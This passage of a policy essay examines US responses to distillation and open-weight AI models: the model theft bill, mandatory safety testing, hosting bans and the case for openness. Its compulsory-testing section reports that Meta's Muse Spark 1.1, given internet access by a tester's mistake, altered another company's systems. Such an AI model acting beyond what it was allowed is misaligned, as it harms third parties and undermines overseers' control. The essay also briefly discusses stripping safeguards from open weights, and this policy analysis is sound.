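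In a July 2026 Anthropic statement, chief executive Dario Amodei distinguished two fears. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger models than America's and use them for military superiority or repression. Open weights are irrelevant to that fear, because the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret for the Chinese army alone. His second fear is that someone will use a model for a cyberattack or biological attack. Open weights matter more there, since nobody can withdraw them. Amodei says that protecting American companies from competition has never been the goal, though Anthropic sells closed models and would benefit from fewer imitators.

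### Penalties for unauthorised distillation

On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, sent federal agencies a memorandum, NSTM-4. It accused mostly Chinese actors of "industrial-scale" campaigns to copy American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, though Defense One (2026) notes that it named no companies. The memorandum commits the administration to sharing information with American AI companies, helping them coordinate and developing good defensive practices with them. Its only promise on penalties is to "explore a range of measures", as Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* points out.

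According to the same article, rival companies have shared little information about distillers because they aren't sure what antitrust law allows, an obstacle the government could easily remove. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issued a joint statement that cleared up a similar doubt about sharing cybersecurity information, and they could do the same for distillation.

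NSTM-4 does link distillation to misuse. In a passage quoted by ASIS International, Kratsios wrote that distillation lets foreign actors "deliberately strip security protocols" from the resulting models. But punishing whoever copied a model would not restore its safeguards. A student model usually lacks most of its teacher's safeguards even if nobody deliberately removes them, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove the rest.

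#### What the House bill would do

Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, H.R. 8283, on 15 April 2026. It would give federal agencies 180 days to identify foreign companies that carried out "model extraction attacks" and the resellers that supply their accounts. The government would publish the attackers' names for up to five years. Officials would vote on adding attackers to the Entity List, a Commerce Department list of foreign organisations that American suppliers generally need a licence to export to. The President could also freeze attackers' property in the United States and forbid Americans to deal with them.

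In the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), a model extraction attack means using a closed American model's capabilities without authorisation to build or improve another model. The attacker must also have evaded access controls, used false credentials or broken terms that specifically forbid training on the outputs. Any one of these is enough, and the penalties can reach a foreign person in any country. Applied to some invented cases, the definition works out roughly like this:

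| Case | Could the bill's penalties apply? | Added risk of misuse |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese company copies Claude through fake accounts and keeps the student on its own servers | Yes | Little |
| A student in Brazil trains a poetry model on 1,000 of a closed model's answers, against its terms | Apparently yes | None |
| An American start-up copies Claude against its terms and publishes the weights | No, because it isn't foreign | Depends on the model |
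| A foreign gang turns the open-weight GLM-5.2 into an attack tool | No, because the teacher is neither closed nor American | Possibly serious |
| A foreign gang downloads a finished student | No, because the gang extracted nothing | Possibly serious |

Whether the bill applies therefore depends on who owns the teacher model and where the copier comes from. Those criteria make sense for protecting American companies or competing with China, but they are a poor way to find dangerous models.

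In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Maldonado supports the bill as a strong starting point but objects to making federal sanctions depend on a company's terms of service. Those terms are private contracts that change often and forbid much that is harmless. Maldonado would define the offence as deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, which would exempt the Brazilian student but still cover the Chinese company.

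Maldonado also objects that the public list would probably rest on what AI companies tell the government, and wants a public summary of the evidence for every name. The September advisory from three American security agencies shows that accusations of copying can contain mistakes. Several of the models it says DeepSeek copied to train V3 and R1 came out after both. A company listed because of such a mistake would have trouble answering evidence it couldn't see.

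Maldonado's other two requests are explicit protection for open-source development, academic research and security testing, and an explanation of how the government's own AI work fits the rules. The Defense Department wants models without restrictions on lawful military use, but commercial models refuse many military requests, so the department has a reason to train around those refusals. Maldonado thinks such training is quite different from fraud when the department has licensed the model, and wants Congress to say so.

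Read literally, the Entity List provision requires a vote only on attacks that happen after the first assessment. The assessment is due within 180 days and the vote within 210, so if officials used all the time allowed, the vote would cover a single month of attacks. It would not cover the campaigns that prompted the bill. The President could still freeze the property of the companies behind those campaigns, and the Commerce Department could use its existing powers to add those companies to the Entity List.

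#### Would penalties deter anyone?

The best argument for penalties is that a foreign company currently faces few consequences for copying. Having its accounts closed is only a nuisance, because it can open more. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, adds that distillation gives China a way around American controls on AI chips, because a company can copy an American model instead of training its own. Just Security also defends making the bill's sanctions optional, since the President could then offer to withhold them from a company that agrees to stop.

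The threat of sanctions works only if companies believe it. Suppose copying is worth $100 million to a company and sanctions would cost it $400 million. The company has a reason to stop only if it thinks the chance of sanctions is above 25%. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimates that the bill would cost $35 million through 2031 and affect very few additional people and companies. Affecting so few may be enough if they include the biggest copiers.

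The Entity List is also a weaker threat to companies that already can't buy the best American chips. The United States put Z.ai on the list in January 2025 for allegedly helping China's military, and Z.ai still released GLM-5.2 seventeen months later. Freezing property and banning payments would do more harm to the targeted companies, but would also harm uninvolved ones. Just Security warns that American firms that have built products on Chinese open-weight models could face hard questions, and that cloud companies could have to do extensive checks.

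The US government has so far not carried out its threats against Chinese laboratories over distillation. In July 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions on laboratories that had built their models on "theft", and said the government was finding watermarks of American models in many Chinese ones. As of mid-October, the government had put no company on the Entity List over distillation, according to Zhou (2026) in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. Fedasiuk (2026) argues in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that the government already has the legal powers it needs and should use them against industrial-scale fraud, without restricting distillation itself.

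The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43–0 in April, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. In June, Huizenga proposed adding it to the annual defence bill. His amendment, published by the House Rules Committee as *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), moves the assessment and the public list from the State Department to the Commerce Department. The model theft bill had not become law by 15 November, when Hansen, in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026), urged Congress to pass it.

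#### What penalties do about misuse

None of these penalties affects someone who already has the weights. A gang that has downloaded Kimi K3 can keep using it even if the United States sanctions Moonshot.

Penalties could reduce later misuse by delaying the next open-weight model. Representative George Whitesides, a Democrat, says that every month without copying is "a month we gain to build the safeguards this technology needs". If penalties widened the gap between open and closed models in computer security from six months to nine, defenders would have three more months to fix old flaws with the best closed models before attackers could download something similar. The delay would help only if defenders had access to those models and fixed the flaws. Fedasiuk expects that stopping the copying would slow Chinese progress without halting it, so the same capability would arrive a little later.

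Harrigan and Whitesides proposed a milder measure in October, the AI Cyber Defense Act. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write voluntary guidance on preventing distillation attacks from Russia, China, Iran and North Korea. NIST would first have to define an attack to exclude the ordinary sharing that open models depend on. This guidance would mostly protect companies' investment. The bill would also have government and industry jointly write voluntary standards for using AI to defend power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure, which has more to do with misuse.

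### Compulsory testing

Anthropic wants all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to undergo compulsory safety tests before release. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biology and signs that a model acts against its developer's intentions. Amodei argues that nobody should decide in advance whether open models are too dangerous, since tests can show whether a particular model is.

The Trump administration began a voluntary review of advanced models in 2026, but it apparently leaves out open-weight ones. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, thinks this makes no sense. During a security test, a testing company's mistake gave Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 access to the internet, and the model altered another company's systems. In August Meta was planning to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy sees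 no reason to exempt the newer model from the tests its predecessor would face because of Meta's business decision to release it openly.

Governments that require testing of open-weight models should require worst-case fine-tuning first, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, so that the results apply to the model a criminal would actually use. This is the better answer to the common objection that such testing is pointless because anyone can remove the safeguards afterwards. MacCarthy replies that people can also remove closed models' safeguards, by distilling or fine-tuning them, and that this is no reason to leave safeguards out. That reply is weaker because removing safeguards from downloaded weights is much easier, and the developer can't respond by closing an account.

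Compulsory testing could also deal with the danger that builds up through many small releases, which no single company can prevent. A government could set one limit for everybody.

The phrase "sufficiently capable" is hard to apply to distilled models. Amodei speaks approvingly of industry proposals that would entirely exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. If regulators judge capability by general intelligence or training computation, they will exempt a small student model that is mediocre at everything except finding software flaws. They could instead set a separate threshold for each dangerous skill and give small developers a free, private set of test tasks.

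Regulators couldn't test every modified model, though. Developers have made more than 200,000 models from Alibaba's Qwen family alone, according to Just Security's *America Needs a New Theory of Technological Power*. Even at $1,000 each, testing them all would cost more than $200 million. Under a workable rule, regulators would test widely used base models at their most dangerous, and test modified versions only when someone has added a dangerous capability.

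Tests also need consequences, and MacCarthy wants a ban on models that fail. A House bill from July 2026 would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). A shutdown order can work for a hosted model, but the decision on an open-weight model has to come before publication. Another House bill, the FRONTIER Act, was still waiting for a committee vote in August. Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

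An American testing law wouldn't bind a Chinese company that publishes its weights in China. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, and thinks China might agree to limited cooperation on biological weapons because they threaten it too. MacCarthy would make testing a condition of selling models in the United States. That would give the government leverage over companies that earn money there, but less over companies that give their models away.

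Opponents of compulsory testing reasonably worry about how a government would use the power. The Commerce Department's action against Fable 5 in June, which had a weak legal basis, supports that worry. A testing law would need published standards, a deadline for each decision and a right of appeal, or officials could use it to favour some companies over others.

Compulsory testing can't help with weights that people already hold. Its value lies entirely in the models that developers haven't published yet.

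### Limits on using or hosting particular models

In July 2026 some American officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. By October, Zhou reports, the restrictions taking shape were narrower and included bans on government purchases. A purchasing ban does not affect criminals' use of these models, though it can be sensible for other reasons, such as a fear of hidden flaws in them.

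Amodei likewise argues that the wider ban would do nothing about misuse, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". It would mostly protect American AI companies from cheaper competitors.

MacCarthy's proposal is more promising because it would apply to any model that had failed a safety test, whatever country it came from. Websites such as Hugging Face would have to remove the model's weights, and American cloud companies would have to stop running it. Critics usually reply that copies spread within minutes and that only law-abiding people would obey the ban. MacCarthy answers that people say the same about guns, but that governments still outlaw guns and child abuse images, with some success.

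Those laws show that a ban can reduce a harm without ending it. Making a model hard to find would deter casual users, and may deter novices most. But unlike a gun, one surviving copy of a model can be duplicated for any number of people, including the organised groups who could do the most damage with it.

Limits on hosting are the only restriction that could affect someone who already holds the weights, and their effect depends on the model's size. Most people would have to rent the chips that Kimi K3 needs. If American cloud companies refused to run it, a gang would need its own hardware or a foreign host. To refuse, the companies would have to find out what their customers were running, which they don't normally do. Limits on hosting work worst against small distilled specialists, because a quantised 27-billion-parameter model fits on a cheap memory stick and runs at home.

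### Preparing defenders and leaving release free

Microsoft organised the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, published on 24 July 2026, and 235 companies and organisations signed it, including Nvidia, Amazon and later OpenAI (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). The signers argue that closed models aren't safe merely because they are closed, since people can still steal or misuse them and they can fail in ways outsiders can't see. They add that if the world depends on a few such models, one failure affects a great many people. With open weights, they argue, thousands of researchers can look for weaknesses and build safeguards.

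The signers also defend distillation as a common, legitimate technique and ask politicians not to confuse it with misappropriation. Many of them have a financial interest in this view. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers to run them.

The letter's best point is that outside researchers need access to model weights. Much of the evidence about refusals and distillation comes from people who could download and retrain models. Hugging Face also needed an open-weight model to investigate its break-in.

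Three days after the letter, Anthropic published a statement in which Amodei agrees with it on several points. He opposes a ban on open-weight models, calls those without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and agrees that targeted legal and commercial rules should deal with distillation. He disagrees that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His counterexample is biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence takes years to produce and distribute.

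Amodei has the better argument about biology, but the letter's case is stronger for software. Once attackers have the weights, the government can do little to stop them from finding flaws, so it has to help defenders fix those flaws first.

This takes a lot of work. In the earlier example, where a program has 20 flaws and the attacker finds half, the defender would have to fix 98% to cut the attacker's chance of getting in to 18%. Unrestricted release alone would not achieve this for a town council with one technician, even if the council could download the same model. Somebody would have to pay for scanning, repairs and replacing equipment that no longer gets updates. The voluntary standards in the AI Cyber Defense Act could guide such organisations but would not fund the work.

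Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, another signer of the letter, has called for American laboratories to distil too. The best argument for this is that foreign companies will keep copying models no matter what Washington says, so if only American companies refrain, the world's free models will be Chinese. H.R. 8283 wouldn't penalise American laboratories for distilling, since it applies penalties only to foreigners.

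But an American company that copied Claude against Anthropic's terms could still face a lawsuit, and if everyone copied freely, companies would have less reason to pay to develop new models. A paid licence to train on a model's answers would partly address both objections. Tan's proposal would not help prevent misuse, because it would put more capable models online, and criminals could use them whichever country they came from.

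### Which measure serves which aim?

| Measure | Protects American companies | Slows China | Reduces misuse of weights already out | Reduces misuse of later models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties for unauthorised distillation | Somewhat | Probably by months | No | Only if defenders use the delay |
| Controls on chip exports | Somewhat | Yes | No | Indirectly |
| Compulsory testing of open and closed models | No | No | No | Yes, if developers can't publish a model that fails |
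| Ban on American firms using Chinese models | Yes | A little | No | No |
| Removing failed models from hosts | No | No | A little, mainly for large models | Somewhat |
| Help for defenders | No | No | Yes, mostly in software | Yes, mostly in software |

The judgements in the table are rough, and the one on chips is the most disputed. Amodei considers chip controls the most direct way to keep China behind. He thinks they also reduce misuse indirectly, because fewer strong models would come from places outside the reach of American law. *America Needs a New Theory of Technological Power* argues that the controls may give the United States more time but can't decide who leads in AI, since Chinese companies have kept releasing better models despite them.

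A government that cares about misuse should put testing and defence first. It can still punish account fraud, which is wrong however the student model is used, but it shouldn't treat this as protection against hackers. Calling distillation theft is also awkward because, as Johnson notes, writers, artists and news organisations are suing American AI companies for training on their work without permission or payment.

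### Who would lose access?

Restrictions on open release would hurt some users much more than others. Most governments, universities and start-ups will never have the money to build a leading model, and many can't afford to rely on expensive closed ones. They can instead adapt an open-weight model to a local language or legal system and run it on their own machines. At the prices in AISI's tests, a university with $1,000 could run about 3,570 security tasks on DeepSeek's V4-Pro, but only 80 on the similarly capable Claude Opus 4.5.

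If the United States restricted only its own companies' open releases, these users would turn to Chinese models, which account for 41% of the past year's downloads on Hugging Face. The number of dangerous models in the world might hardly change. If the United States instead froze Chinese developers' property, American websites and cloud companies might stop offering their models, and a researcher in Kenya could lose access because of a dispute between Anthropic and Alibaba. The Treasury could limit this disruption with a general licence that lets anyone keep using weights published before the sanctions.

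The case for openness is strongest for models that add little danger, which is nearly all of them. It doesn't justify letting a company publish a model that would help a small group cause a pandemic, since poorer countries with weak health systems would probably suffer most. If governments tested only for the most dangerous skills, the great majority of open models could still be released. Withholding the rest would still hurt some defenders, because a model that is good at attacking software is often good at defending it, and the organisations with the least money would be the last to get an alternative.
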